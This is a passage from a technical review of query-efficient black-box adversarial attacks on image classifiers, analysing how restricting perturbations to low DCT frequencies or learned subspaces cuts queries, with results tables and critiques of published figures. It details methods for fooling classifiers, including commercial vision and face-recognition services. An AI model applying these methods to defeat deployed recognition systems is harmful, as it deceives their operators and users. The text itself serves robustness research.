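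The slow start at low ratios may instead come from the images on which the attack does badly, because these dominate the average MSE. At r = 1/32, even the white-box attack failed on 44% of images.

Hyperband also makes the query counts hard to interpret. If each of four runs lasts 500 iterations before Hyperband first stops any of them, the attacker has made 2,000 queries by then, which is more than the median of 1,128 for a complete attack. Either more than half of the attacks succeeded before that point, or the 500 iterations are a total across runs, or the count omits the runs that Hyperband stopped. In the last case, the true reduction in queries would be smaller than the published one.

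### Estimating the direction of the boundary

The boundary attack gets little information from a rejected step. Some later attacks use rejected steps as well as accepted ones to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. They try small random steps, give each a plus or minus sign depending on the label it produces, and average the results.

Li and colleagues built their attack, QEBA, on HopSkipJump, an existing attack that draws these steps from the full space. Each round spends 100 queries on the estimate, moves the image along it, and returns to the boundary by a binary search towards the original. They compared HopSkipJump with three versions of QEBA that draw the steps from subspaces of 9,408 dimensions:

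- patterns made by enlarging a small grid with bilinear interpolation;
- the lowest quarter of DCT frequencies along each axis (r = 1/4);
- the directions in which the gradients of five other networks vary most, which Li and colleagues found by principal component analysis (PCA) on 280,000 images.

The attacks were targeted, on 50 pairs of ImageNet images and a ResNet-18. These are the shares that reached an MSE of 0.001:

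| Source of the random steps | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full space (HopSkipJump) | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Enlarged small grid | 40% | 74% | 98% |
| Low-frequency DCT | 42% | 76% | 96% |
| PCA of other networks' gradients | 36% | 74% | 98% |

One pair accounts for two percentage points, so the three subspaces are effectively tied. Li and colleagues expected this for the first two, which both rely on neighbouring pixels having similar gradients. They suspect that 280,000 images were too few for the PCA. An attacker can therefore use a DCT, which needs no other model and no training data, and do about as well as with a subspace fitted to real gradients. The DCT attack still had a large advantage over HopSkipJump after 20,000 queries, when 66% of its runs had reached the stricter MSE limit of 0.0001, compared with 28% for HopSkipJump.

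When QEBA attacks a real service, rounding changes its tiny trial steps because an uploaded image has only 256 brightness levels. Li and colleagues correct for this by rounding the image themselves and using the rounded step in the average. With that correction, their attacks on two commercial face-recognition services produced smaller and smoother perturbations than HopSkipJump did.

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, provide a more direct test, because they ran the same attack with and without the DCT restriction. GeoDA treats the boundary as flat. It estimates the normal, goes back to the original image, and walks from there along the estimated normal until the label changes. Then it repeats the estimate at the new boundary point, with more queries each time. The attacks were untargeted, on 350 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50. The table gives the median size of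 the perturbation:

| Queries | ℓ2, full space | ℓ2, low-frequency | ℓ∞, full space | ℓ∞, low-frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 11.76 | 8.16 | 0.053 | 0.022 |
| 5,000 | 3.35 | 2.51 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| 20,000 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

The restriction to low frequencies shortens GeoDA's ℓ2 perturbation by 31% at 1,000 queries, 25% at 5,000 and only 5% at 20,000. In the flat-boundary model, the perturbation's length is M divided by the cosine similarity between the estimated and true normals. The 31% reduction at 1,000 queries therefore corresponds to a cosine similarity about 1.4 times as high, or a gain of about 2.

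The shrinking advantage fits the ceiling of √α on the accuracy of a restricted estimate. The white-box rows in the same table seem to count against this explanation, but they are probably on a different scale. They list median ℓ2 norms of about 0.03, which would mean that both versions of GeoDA still produced perturbations more than thirty times larger than necessary at 20,000 queries, nowhere near a ceiling. Guo and colleagues found an average norm of about 2.0 with the same kind of white-box attack on the same architecture.

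Under an ℓ∞ limit, the advantage does not shrink, and the low-frequency perturbations are less than half the size at every query budget. GeoDA takes the sign of the estimated normal here, which reintroduces high frequencies. That could explain why the advantage lasts, but not why it is already so large at 1,000 queries. The flat-boundary model predicts roughly the same ratio for both norms.

Rahmati and colleagues also ran the original boundary attack, and its median ℓ2 norm was 24.67 after 5,000 queries. In Guo and colleagues' implementation, the norm fell below 12.27 after a median of 4,020 queries, so they probably did not compare their low-frequency version with a weak baseline.

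### Searching without an estimate

*SurFree* tries random directions one at a time instead of using queries to estimate the normal. Each direction is perpendicular to the line segment from the original image to the current boundary point, and together they define a plane. In that plane, the attack searches along the circle that has the segment as its diameter. Every other point on the circle is closer to the original than the current boundary point is, so any mislabelled image it finds there is an improvement. If the boundary is flat, the closest boundary point in the plane also lies on the circle.

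The attack draws each direction by giving low-frequency DCT coefficients random values of −1, 0 or 1 and setting the rest to zero. The saving from a single direction is again proportional to its squared overlap with the gradient, so low frequencies should help by the same factor αd/m. *SurFree* reports better results with a DCT on 8 × 8 blocks than on the whole image. Blocks allow sharp edges at their borders, so the best directions for this attack may not be strictly smooth.

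*CGBA* (2023) combines the two approaches. It estimates the normal from label flips, then searches along the same kind of circle in the plane that contains that normal. The search follows an arc that is certain to cross the boundary, so it doesn't depend on the boundary being flat. In the paper's experiments, a larger reduction factor f keeps fewer frequencies. SurFree did best at f = 2, while CGBA did significantly better than SurFree in the reduced subspaces.

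One possible reason for the difference is that SurFree does not estimate a normal, which is the step most hampered by a large number of dimensions. SurFree can make progress with any direction that has some overlap with the gradient.

The same experiments suggest that the boundary's shape depends on whether the attack is targeted. *CGBA* describes a boundary with low curvature for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, it describes a strongly curved boundary around a narrow region and uses a separate search, CGBA-H. Calculations that assume a flat boundary are therefore safer for GeoDA's untargeted results than for QEBA's targeted ones.

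### Newer attacks

Two attacks from 2026 use low frequencies less directly. One is DPAttack, from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, which works under an ℓ∞ limit. It belongs to a family of attacks that change every pixel value by the same amount and search only for the sign of each change. Its predecessors, RayS and ADBA, start with every sign positive, which brightens the whole image uniformly, the lowest-frequency change possible. They then flip the signs of large groups of pixel values, and later of smaller ones.

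DPAttack builds a more detailed start without using any queries. It splits the original image into blocks, takes the DCT of each, and measures how much each coefficient varies from block to block. It then draws random coefficients with the same variances, inverts the transform and keeps only the signs. Natural images vary most at low frequencies, so the start is mostly low-frequency within each block, although there is no frequency cutoff. Taking signs and joining blocks both add high frequencies.

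The justification is that networks are most sensitive where clean images vary most, but the evidence is uneven. In the brightness channel, to which the networks were most sensitive, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 for a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches) but 0.03 for a ResNet-50. The correlation was above 0.9 in the ResNet-50's two colour channels.

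The starting point is much closer to the boundary, at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.078 on a ResNet-50, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 55% of 200 ImageNet images within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for ADBA. Within 1,000 queries, the rates were close, at 97.5% and 93.5%. These query counts are not comparable with Guo and colleagues' 1,128, because changing every pixel value by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 norm of 19.4, well above 12.27.

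An ablation separates the start from the search that follows. It gives the success rates within 500 queries, on a vision transformer and on a WideResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training:

| Starting direction | Search | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained WideResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All signs positive | ADBA's | 75.5% | 45.0% |
| Block DCT | ADBA's | 75.5% | 28.5% |
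| All signs positive | DPAttack's | 75.5% | 45.0% |
| Block DCT | DPAttack's | 85.5% | 47.0% |

With ADBA's search, the DCT start doesn't help on one network and hurts on the other. It helps only with DPAttack's own search, which flips each run of equal signs as a unit instead of dividing the image at fixed places. Even that combination gains only two points on the adversarially trained network. So the low-frequency start is useful mainly because it gives the search sensible groups of signs to flip together.

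The pieces can't match the gradient everywhere. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* found that, in convolutional networks, the sign of the strongest 2% of gradient entries changes almost from one pixel to the next.

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, run CGBA's search on a compressed code of the image instead of on its pixels. The code comes from an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a shorter code and the other rebuilds the image from it. After the search, the attack decodes both the original code and the altered one, and adds the difference between the two rebuilt images to the original image. Flaws that appear in both rebuilt images largely cancel out. Like the DCT, the decoder limits the attacker to a small set of structured patterns,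 but it learned those patterns from photographs.

The new attack needed smaller perturbations than a low-frequency baseline on one network and larger ones on another. The baseline was CGBA, which in these tests used a low-frequency subspace with f = 4. In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries, the average ℓ2 norm was 2.4 for the new attack and 9.5 for CGBA. On a vision transformer, it was 3.1 for the new attack and 1.7 for CGBA.

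CGBA's result on ResNet-50 looks oddly weak. Its median after 5,000 queries was 9.4, while the low-frequency version of the older GeoDA had reached 2.51 on the same architecture. The images and trained weights may differ, but the baseline may also have had unfavourable settings.

Low-frequency sampling remains a common setting for attacks that estimate the boundary's normal, and Khine and colleagues used it for CGBA. But ADBA, a 2025 attack that was the strongest of its kind before DPAttack, uses no frequency transform.

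Khine and colleagues ran CGBA only with the low-frequency restriction, so it is harder to tell how much the restriction still adds to the newer attacks. Their closest comparison is with HopSkipJump, which searches the full space but also differs from CGBA in other ways. On the ResNet-50, CGBA's perturbations were smaller after 1,000 queries, with an average norm of 23.0 against 29.0, but larger after 10,000, with 9.5 against 4.7. This would be consistent with low frequencies speeding up the early search and holding back the late one. On the vision transformer, however, CGBA's perturbations were smaller at both budgets.

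## How do attacks that see confidence scores use low frequencies?

An attacker who sees confidence scores learns how much each trial step helped. A score-based attack can therefore start at the original image and move away from it, keeping the steps that lower the correct class's score. It doesn't need a mislabelled image to start from, but unlike the boundary attack, it can fail by running out of queries before the label changes.

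### Estimating the gradient from scores

Natural evolution strategies (NES) is a general method for optimising a function without access to its gradient. To use it on a classifier, the attacker adds B random noise patterns η to the current image z, queries the model on each result, and weights each pattern by the loss ℓ it produced:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ell(z+\eta_i)\,\eta_i$$

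Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in each entry of η. For small noise, ℓ(z + η) is close to ℓ(z) + ∇ℓ·η. After multiplying by η, the first term averages to zero and the second to σ²∇ℓ, so the estimate is right on average. The attacker takes a step along the estimated gradient, clips the perturbation to the size limit, and repeats.

Guo and colleagues' low-frequency version changes only the noise, drawing it from the low-frequency subspace S. The formula stays the same, but its average becomes P_S∇ℓ, the part of the gradient inside S.

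They tested both versions in targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, with r = 1/2, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 and at most 100,000 queries. The median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444, a factor of 1.8. The mean fell by the same factor, from 31,879 to 17,558, and the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. The medians slightly understate the benefit because they cover only successful runs, and the low-frequency version also succeeded on some images where the original failed.

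At r = 1/2 the attacker keeps a quarter of the dimensions, so the gain αd/m is 4α, which is at most 4. If queries fell in proportion to the gain, a 1.8-fold reduction would mean α = 0.45. This is only slightly above the 0.40 estimated for r = 1/8, although the subspace has 16 times as many dimensions.

The proportional rule may be the wrong one here, though, because it gives the number of queries needed to reach a fixed accuracy. An attacker who uses the same number of queries on every step, and takes steps of fixed length, gets a more accurate direction instead of saving queries. Progress per step then grows with the cosine similarity, which rises by the square root of the gain. In that case, the improvement at r = 1/2 is at most a factor of 2, and a factor of 1.8 implies that α is about 0.81.

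Neither reading explains why, as Guo and colleagues report, this attack was not very sensitive to the choice of r. The estimated gain of 26 at r = 1/8 should have made that ratio clearly better. The gradient towards an arbitrary target class may be less smooth than the gradient towards the nearest wrong one. Clipping may also contribute, because entries that have reached the limit can add nothing more.

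### SimBA: one direction at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, dispense with the gradient estimate. Their attack, SimBA, works through a fixed set of perpendicular directions, each of length 1:

1. Pick at random a direction q that the attack has not yet tried.
2. Query the current image plus εq. If the correct class's score falls, keep the step.
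3. If it doesn't, query the current image minus εq, and keep that step if the score falls.
4. If neither sign helps, discard q. Repeat until the label changes.

In a targeted attack, the attacker keeps steps that raise the target class's score.

Because the directions are perpendicular, the size of the perturbation is easy to bound. After T directions,

$$\delta_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t q_t, \qquad a_t \in \{-\varepsilon, 0, \varepsilon\}$$

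and when one squares this sum, every product of two different directions is zero. Only the squares of the coefficients remain:

$$\lVert\delta_T\rVert_2^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t^2 \le T\varepsilon^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert\delta_T\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{T}\,\varepsilon$$

The two sides are equal if the attack keeps a step in every direction. With the experiments' step size of ε = 0.2, 100 kept steps give a norm of 2 and 400 give a norm of 4. Halving ε allows four times as many steps for the same norm.

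The set of directions can be any orthonormal basis. In the pixel basis, each step changes one colour value of one pixel. In the DCT basis (SimBA-DCT), each step adds or subtracts one wave. SimBA-DCT starts with the lowest 1/8 of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 whenever it has tried them all. If these fractions apply to each axis, as r does, it begins with 28 frequencies per axis, or 2,352 directions.

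On a ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting a direction lowered the correct class's score for 98% of the low-frequency DCT directions, but for only 73% of pixel directions. At those rates, a successful step takes about 1.5 queries in the DCT basis and 2.2 in the pixel basis.

If the score were a linear function of the image, both figures would be close to 100%, because reversing a step that raises the score would lower it. A direction fails only when the score curves upwards along it enough to outweigh the slope. Low-frequency directions have steeper slopes on average, so fewer of them should fail.

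Steeper slopes probably don't explain the whole difference. If the slopes follow a bell curve and the curvature is the same for both kinds of direction, the DCT slopes would have to be about 14 times steeper than the pixel slopes to cut the failures from 27% to 2%. But a subspace with 1/64 of the dimensions can make the typical slope at most √64 = 8 times steeper, so pixel directions must have some other disadvantage. The gradient may be concentrated in a few pixels, which would leave most of the others with almost no slope. Changing a single value by 0.2, or 51 brightness steps, may also meet stronger curvature than adding a faint wave does.

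### SimBA on ImageNet

Guo, Gardner and colleagues ran both versions on 1,000 ImageNet images, again against a ResNet-50:

| Attack | Basis | Success | Median queries | Mean queries | Mean ℓ2 norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untargeted | Pixel | 98.6% | 944 | 1,665 | 3.98 |
| Untargeted | Low-frequency DCT | 97.8% | 582 | 1,283 | 3.06 |
| Targeted | Pixel | 100% | 7,038 | 7,899 | 9.53 |
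| Targeted | Low-frequency DCT | 96.5% | 4,854 | 8,824 | 7.04 |

In the untargeted attacks, the DCT basis cut the median number of queries by a factor of 1.6, less than the flat-boundary model predicts. In that model, each kept step moves the image towards the boundary by ε times the direction's overlap with the gradient, and restricting the attack to low frequencies multiplies the typical overlap by the square root of the gain. With a gain of 26, SimBA-DCT should need about a fifth as many kept steps as the pixel-basis attack. The mean norms correspond to roughly 400 kept steps in the pixel basis and 230 in the DCT basis, a ratio of 1.7, which implies a gain of only about 3. This is another sign that the white-box estimate of α at r = 1/8 is too high.

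In targeted attacks, SimBA-DCT needed half as many queries on average as low-frequency NES and produced perturbations of about the same length (7.04 against 6.92), although NES worked under an ℓ∞ limit and on a separately trained ResNet-50. SimBA also generally needed fewer queries in the DCT basis than in the pixel basis on other networks. A DenseNet-121 misclassified nearly every image after 6,000 queries in the pixel basis and after 4,000 in the DCT basis. Inception v3 was harder to attack and needed more than 10,000 queries for some images.

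Seeing confidence scores can help an attack more than restricting it to low frequencies. On Google Cloud Vision, Guo, Gardner and colleagues tried to remove the top three labels from each of 50 images. SimBA succeeded on about 70% of them within 5,000 queries. The low-frequency boundary attack, which ignores the scores, succeeded on 25%.

### Why a few images take so long

Targeted attacks in the DCT basis need fewer queries at the median than those in the pixel basis but more on average, because most images become easier to attack while a few become much harder or impossible. After 60,000 queries, SimBA-DCT had still failed on about 2.5% of images according to the paper's text, or 3.5% according to its table, while the pixel version had succeeded on every image.

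If the mean counts each failed attack as 60,000 queries, the failures add between 1,500 and 2,100 queries to it, more than the 925-query gap between the two bases. If the mean covers only successful attacks, as the table's caption suggests, the successful attacks that needed many queries must account for the gap.

For some images, the low-frequency subspace contains no small enough perturbation that reaches the target class. SimBA limits the size quite strictly because it uses each direction only once. No wave can have a coefficient larger than 0.2, and the first 2,352 directions together cannot produce a norm above 9.7. If an image's gradient depends heavily on a few smooth waves, the attack cannot add more of those waves once it has used them. After the first 2,352 directions, it has to turn to finer waves, each of which usually helps less.

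SimBA makes at most two queries per direction, so the first 2,352 directions take at most 4,704 queries. The median targeted run took 4,854, so more than half of the successful targeted runs went beyond r = 1/8, if the fractions apply to each axis.

The failures are more surprising, because by then the attack has moved beyond very low frequencies. A targeted run can try up to 30,000 directions, enough to reach about 100 frequencies per axis, or r = 0.45. The pixel version has the same limit, which covers a random fifth of all the pixel values, and it succeeded on every image. So for a few images, the smoothest fifth of the directions worked less well than a random fifth of the pixels. Guo, Gardner and colleagues suggest choosing the frequency range separately for each image, as Hyperband does for the boundary attack.

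### The DCT basis did not help on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels, SimBA-DCT did slightly worse than SimBA. In targeted attacks on 1,000 images, both succeeded every time, but SimBA-DCT needed a mean of 353 queries (median 312), compared with 322 (median 297) for SimBA. SimBA-DCT's perturbations were also a little larger, with a mean norm of 2.21 compared with 2.04.

Guo, Gardner and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to the images' lower dimension. An unrestricted attacker has only 3,072 directions to search, so there are fewer queries to save. But a given r removes the same share of the dimensions at any image size, so the largest possible gain, d/m, is as high as on ImageNet. If the low frequencies bring no benefit at all, they must also hold less of the gradient than they do on ImageNet, and other evidence points to the same difference between the two datasets.

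One possible reason is the scale of the waves. At r = 1/8, the finest wave on a 224-pixel image repeats every 17 pixels, fine enough to trace parts of an object. On a 32-pixel image, the finest wave repeats every 21 pixels, about two-thirds of the image's width. The smaller image has only 48 directions that smooth, so with the ImageNet settings SimBA-DCT soon has to move on to finer waves.

### Changing one wave or all of them

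In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) searched the same kind of subspace with a method that moves a population of candidate perturbations. Each candidate drifts towards a weighted average that favours better candidates, and also moves at random by an amount that depends on its distance from that average. NES, by contrast, draws fresh noise around a single point at every step.

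Roith and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on the DCT coefficients with an ℓ2 limit of 3.0. On CIFAR-10, successful attacks took a mean of 173 queries with consensus-based optimisation and 314 with NES, and both methods succeeded on nearly every image. On ImageNet, with 2,352 coefficients to choose, NES did better. Against a ResNet-50, it succeeded on 91.8% of images, compared with 33.7% for consensus-based optimisation.

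The smooth subspace itself was not the obstacle, because in another test the same method searched patterns enlarged from a small grid and failed on only 0.1% of images against the same architecture. It also needed about a quarter as many queries as NES. That test's ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 permits ℓ2 norms up to 19.4, so the method had far more room. It seems to do well only when the budget is large enough that adversarial perturbations are plentiful.

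Roith and colleagues borrowed SimBA's central idea and changed the random moves so that each altered a single DCT coefficient instead of all 2,352. This raised the success rate on the ResNet-50 from 33.7% to 77.0%. NES still succeeded more often, but the modified method used slightly fewer queries on average when failed runs were included (3,101 against 3,320). Both versions could search the same low-frequency subspace, so how an attacker searches a subspace can matter as much as the choice of subspace.

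Their comparison with SimBA-DCT is less informative. The table lists the original success rate of 97.8%, measured on a ResNet-50, among results for Inception v3. When they ran the published code on Inception v3, SimBA-DCT succeeded on 86.9% of images. They suggest that a mismatch in the set-up, such as different images, might explain the drop, but the change of network could explain it too, since Inception v3 was the hardest of the three networks to attack in the original tests. SimBA-DCT's perturbations in the new run also had a mean norm of 4.6, well over the limit of 3.0 that applied to the other methods. On CIFAR-10, the table compares SimBA-DCT's targeted result with untargeted results for all the other methods.

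### Using scores at the boundary

*GSBA$^K$* combines scores with the geometric search of CGBA. Starting from the original image, it makes 30 queries with noise from the lowest 6.25% of DCT coefficients (r = 1/4). In an untargeted attack, it weights each noise pattern by how much it narrows the gap between the probabilities of the correct class and the strongest wrong class. It steps in the resulting direction and repeats until the label changes. Then it follows the boundary as CGBA does, but weights the noise by the scores instead of only by the labels.

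The main comparison is with Square Attack, a strong score-based attack that adds small blocks of noise at random places and keeps those that help. The table shows the shares of 1,000 ImageNet images on which each attack fooled a ResNet-50 within the norm limit:

| Attack type and ℓ2 limit | Queries | Square Attack | GSBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untargeted, 1 | 1,000 | 26.5% | 29.2% |
| Untargeted, 1 | 10,000 | 58.1% | 76.8% |
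| Untargeted, 1 | 30,000 | 76.1% | 87.9% |
| Untargeted, 2 | 1,000 | 50.7% | 50.4% |
| Untargeted, 2 | 10,000 | 85.6% | 94.6% |
| Targeted, 4 | 10,000 | 35.5% | 71.6% |
| Targeted, 4 | 40,000 | 79.6% | 98.6% |

The two untargeted attacks perform equally well with 1,000 queries, but GSBA pulls ahead as the query budget grows. They differ in almost every respect, so we can't tell from the table how much of GSBA's lead comes from using low frequencies. The results show that a subspace with 6.25% of the dimensions is large enough to contain very small adversarial perturbations.

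Seeing confidence scores also helps an attack a great deal. After 1,000 queries, GSBA's untargeted perturbations had a median norm of about 2. The low-frequency version of GeoDA, which sees only labels, had a median of 8.16 after the same number of queries on the same architecture.

Each of these successful perturbations crosses the decision boundary, so its norm is an upper bound on the image's distance from the boundary. For 87.9% of the images, the boundary lies within a distance of 1 along some direction in the r = 1/4 subspace. It lies within 2 for 99.3% of the images and within 4 for all of them. Together, these bounds imply a root-mean-square distance of at most 1.2. The Carlini–Wagner attack of Guo and colleagues had a root-mean-square norm of about 2.0 on the same architecture, even though it could use every frequency and had access to the gradients.

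That attack therefore did not come close to finding the best perturbations, unless the two samples of images differ greatly. This gives more reason to suspect that the estimate of α = 0.40 at r = 1/8, which relies on that attack, is too high. A lower α would also fit the modest query savings of SimBA-DCT and low-frequency NES.

### A model with no decision boundary

Using low frequencies also reduces the number of queries needed to attack models that have no decision boundary. *AdvSplat* attacks models that build three-dimensional scenes and assign no labels. The attacker tries to make the pictures rendered from the scene as wrong as possible while keeping changes to the input photographs within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

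In each block of 8 × 8 pixels, the attack perturbs the 3 × 3 lowest-frequency DCT coefficients, 14% of the total. One version estimates gradients with NES. It queries each noise pattern with both signs and uses the difference, so the constant term in the loss cancels exactly instead of only on average. The other version uses CMA-ES, which draws a batch of candidates, keeps the better half, and uses them to adjust the distribution it draws the next batch from.

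With equal numbers of samples, both versions reached a higher loss when they drew noise from the low-frequency coefficients than from the full pixel space, averaged over three reconstruction models and two datasets. For one of the models, DepthSplat, the attack with NES more than doubled a standard measure of perceptual error, from 0.228 to 0.581.

This suggests that low frequencies help because the loss is more sensitive to them, and that the shape of a classifier's boundary is not essential. However, the NES version takes the sign of the estimated gradient, so its final perturbation also contains higher frequencies. The test has no control with random directions or high-frequency coefficients, so it cannot show that smoothness was the property that mattered.

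### Learning the subspace instead

An attacker can also learn a subspace from the gradients of another network. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, compute the gradients of a publicly available reference model on several thousand images and emphasise the pixels that mattered most to its decisions. They then train an autoencoder to compress and rebuild these gradients. To attack a target, they decode random codes into noise patterns, which replace the random noise in an existing attack.

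Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that, at any one image, a classifier with C classes has only C score gradients. A gradient-based attack step therefore lies in a space of at most C dimensions. That space changes from image to image, so experiments, rather than this argument, have to show that one small subspace works for all images.

"Low rank" has a second meaning in their work, different from "low frequency". They treat each colour channel of a perturbation as a matrix and find that a few of its singular values account for most of it. Each singular value measures the strength of one row-and-column pattern in the matrix. For example, a fine checkerboard has rank 1 but consists of the highest frequencies an image can hold.

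Attacks need many fewer queries in the learned subspace than in the full space. Liu and colleagues first applied the subspace to Bandits, the score-based attack from *Prior Convictions*, with up to 10,000 queries. The median ℓ2 norm of the perturbations fell from 10.55 to 4.00 on ImageNet and from 11.18 to 2.73 on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. They also applied it to HopSkipJump, which uses only labels. On the bird photographs, HopSkipJump needed about 10,000 queries in the full space to reduce the network's accuracy to 66% under a norm limit of 2, but fewer than 1,000 in the subspace. The benefit was smaller on ImageNet, where the median norm fell from 1.63 to 1.07 on a vision transformer.

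They did not test a DCT subspace, so the two can only be compared indirectly. For score-based attacks, the published results are better for the DCT. SimBA-DCT reached a mean norm of 3.06 with a mean of 1,283 queries, and GSBA kept the norm within 1 on 76.8% of images after 10,000 queries, while the learned subspace gave a median norm of 4.00 with up to 10,000 queries. Much of that difference probably comes from the search methods and the networks. Bandits is a weaker starting point than SimBA, and it performed worse here than in the tests of Guo, Gardner and colleagues, where its mean norm was 5.00.

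For label-only attacks, the learned subspace has the larger published reduction in queries, tenfold on bird photographs compared with roughly twofold for the DCT version of QEBA. But QEBA's attacks were targeted and used ImageNet, and bird photographs favour a learned subspace because a network that only distinguishes birds relies on a narrower set of features.

A learned subspace also requires more from the attacker than a DCT subspace, which needs no other model or data. The attacker needs a reference model whose gradients resemble the target's, a collection of images, and enough computing power to train an autoencoder, although this preparation uses no queries to the target. The gradients don't have to match closely. Against a bird classifier, an autoencoder trained on gradients from pictures of celebrity faces gave a median norm of about 0.76, compared with about 0.6 for one trained on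 ImageNet pictures and 1.81 for the unrestricted attack.

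## Does the gain come from low frequency or only from fewer dimensions?

Restricting an attack to low frequencies makes the perturbation smooth and also leaves fewer directions to search. By the random-subspace law, having fewer directions brings no gain in itself, but most of the query-attack experiments lacked a control that could confirm this. Sharma and colleagues provided one by running the same attack with four masks that keep equal numbers of DCT coefficients from different parts of the spectrum.

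### Four masks of equal size

Sharma and colleagues used the momentum iterative method, a white-box attack that won a 2017 competition on attacking and defending ImageNet classifiers. Each step follows the sign of a running total of past gradients instead of the current gradient alone. They used 1,000 images from the competition, at 299 × 299 pixels. The ℓ∞ limit was 16/255 for untargeted attacks, which ran for 1 or 10 iterations, and 32/255 for targeted attacks, which ran for 10.

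Each mask keeps about n² of the 299² coefficients in a colour channel, with n = 256, 128, 64 or 32. These sizes correspond to 73%, 18.3%, 4.6% and 1.1% of the coefficients. At n = 128, solving for equal counts gives these masks:

| Mask | Waves it keeps | Period along the faster axis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Both frequencies are below 128 | 4.7 pixels or more |
| Middle | The higher frequency is between 191 and 229 | 2.6 to 3.1 pixels |
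| High | The higher frequency is 270 or above | 2.0 to 2.2 pixels |
| Random | At least one frequency is in a random set of 29 | Any |

The middle mask leaves out as many lower coefficients as higher ones. Most coefficients belong to fine waves, so even the middle waves repeat about every 3 pixels along one axis. The experiment therefore compares smooth patterns with two kinds of fine detail. It has no separate mask for moderately coarse patterns, such as waves that repeat every 10 pixels.

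The low-frequency mask beat the other three masks in every setting, whether the attacker targeted the network that supplied the gradients or a different one. Smoothing or resizing the perturbation gave the same pattern. The other three masks generally did worse than no mask.

The random mask most directly tests the effect of using fewer dimensions. At n = 128 it keeps almost every coefficient with the same probability, 18.3%, so on average it captures about 18.3% of the gradient's squared length, however the gradient is distributed. In the flat-boundary model, this makes the boundary 1/√0.183 ≈ 2.3 times as far away, as it would be in any random subspace of that size. The low mask has the same number of dimensions but does better, so its advantage must come from capturing a larger share of the useful directions, not from reducing the dimension.

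### Clean networks show no gain

Beating a random mask is a weaker result than beating an unrestricted attack. Against NasNet, a large network with ordinary training, the low-frequency mask did worse than no mask. It also did not improve transfer between networks with ordinary training, where the attacker computed the perturbation on Inception v3, or on a group of three networks, and used it against NasNet.

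The low mask did help against an Inception-ResNet that had undergone adversarial training, which means it was trained on adversarially perturbed images to make it more robust. Those perturbations had been computed on several other networks. In white-box attacks on the Inception-ResNet, the mask raised the success rate of the one-iteration untargeted attack and the ten-iteration targeted attack, but made little difference to the ten-iteration untargeted attack. The mask also improved untargeted transfer to this network from other models, but targeted transfer failed with or without it.

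The low-frequency attack was about as successful on NasNet as on the adversarially trained network, but the unrestricted attack was much more successful on NasNet. This difference explains the mask's apparent benefit. Sharma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training had removed vulnerabilities mainly outside the low frequencies.

### Why gradients change the answer

These results seem to conflict with the query savings, because the boundary attack of Guo and colleagues also targeted an undefended network and needed fewer queries at low frequencies. But the attackers differ in what they know. Restricting the search only removes options for an attacker who can already find the best perturbation, but when an attacker has to guess, the restriction can help by improving the guesses.

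The earlier example for r = 1/8, with α = 0.40 and exact scores, shows the size of both effects. On a flat boundary, each attacker has to travel this far:

| Attacker | Unrestricted | Low frequencies only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the gradient | 1 margin | 1.6 margins |
| Estimates it with 2,352 queries | 8 margins | 1.6 margins |

Restricting the perturbation to low frequencies makes it 1.6 times as long for the attacker with gradients and a fifth as long for the attacker without them. If α were 0.20, the low-frequency distance would be 2.2 margins, still far below the 8 margins that the attacker without gradients needs when unrestricted. Once that attacker can make about 60,000 queries per gradient estimate, the restriction lengthens the perturbation for both attackers.

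This explanation needs a correction, because the low mask sometimes helped a white-box attacker against the adversarially trained network. A one-iteration attack computes the gradient only at the starting image, then moves the full 16/255. On a curved loss surface, that gradient may be inaccurate by the end of the step. If the fine detail in the gradient changes fastest, removing it leaves the more reliable part. The results fit this account. The mask's advantage disappeared when the untargeted attack could recompute the gradient ten times, but remained for the harder targeted attack. Sharma and colleagues describe low-frequency perturbations as needing fewer iterations, much as the query attacks need fewer queries.

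### When should it help transfer?

A transfer attacker has an exact gradient, but for the wrong network. The flat-boundary model can show when the attacker should discard the high frequencies. Let both networks hold a share α of their squared gradient at low frequencies. Let c_L be the cosine similarity between the low-frequency parts of the two gradients, and c_H the similarity between the remaining parts. A step along the full source gradient has an overlap with the target's gradient of

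$$\alpha c_L + (1-\alpha)c_H$$

and a step of the same ℓ2 length along the low-frequency part alone has an overlap of √α · c_L. If c_L is positive, the restricted step is better only when

$$\frac{c_H}{c_L} < \frac{\sqrt{\alpha}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

The right-hand side is 0.31 for α = 0.20 and 0.39 for α = 0.40, and it can't exceed one half. The low mask should therefore help only when the two networks are less than about half as similar on fine detail as on smooth patterns. In a white-box attack, both similarities are 1, so the mask never helps. The mask doesn't improve attacks between clean networks, which suggests that these networks are fairly similar on fine detail. Sharma and colleagues similarly conclude that undefended networks share vulnerabilities beyond the low frequencies.

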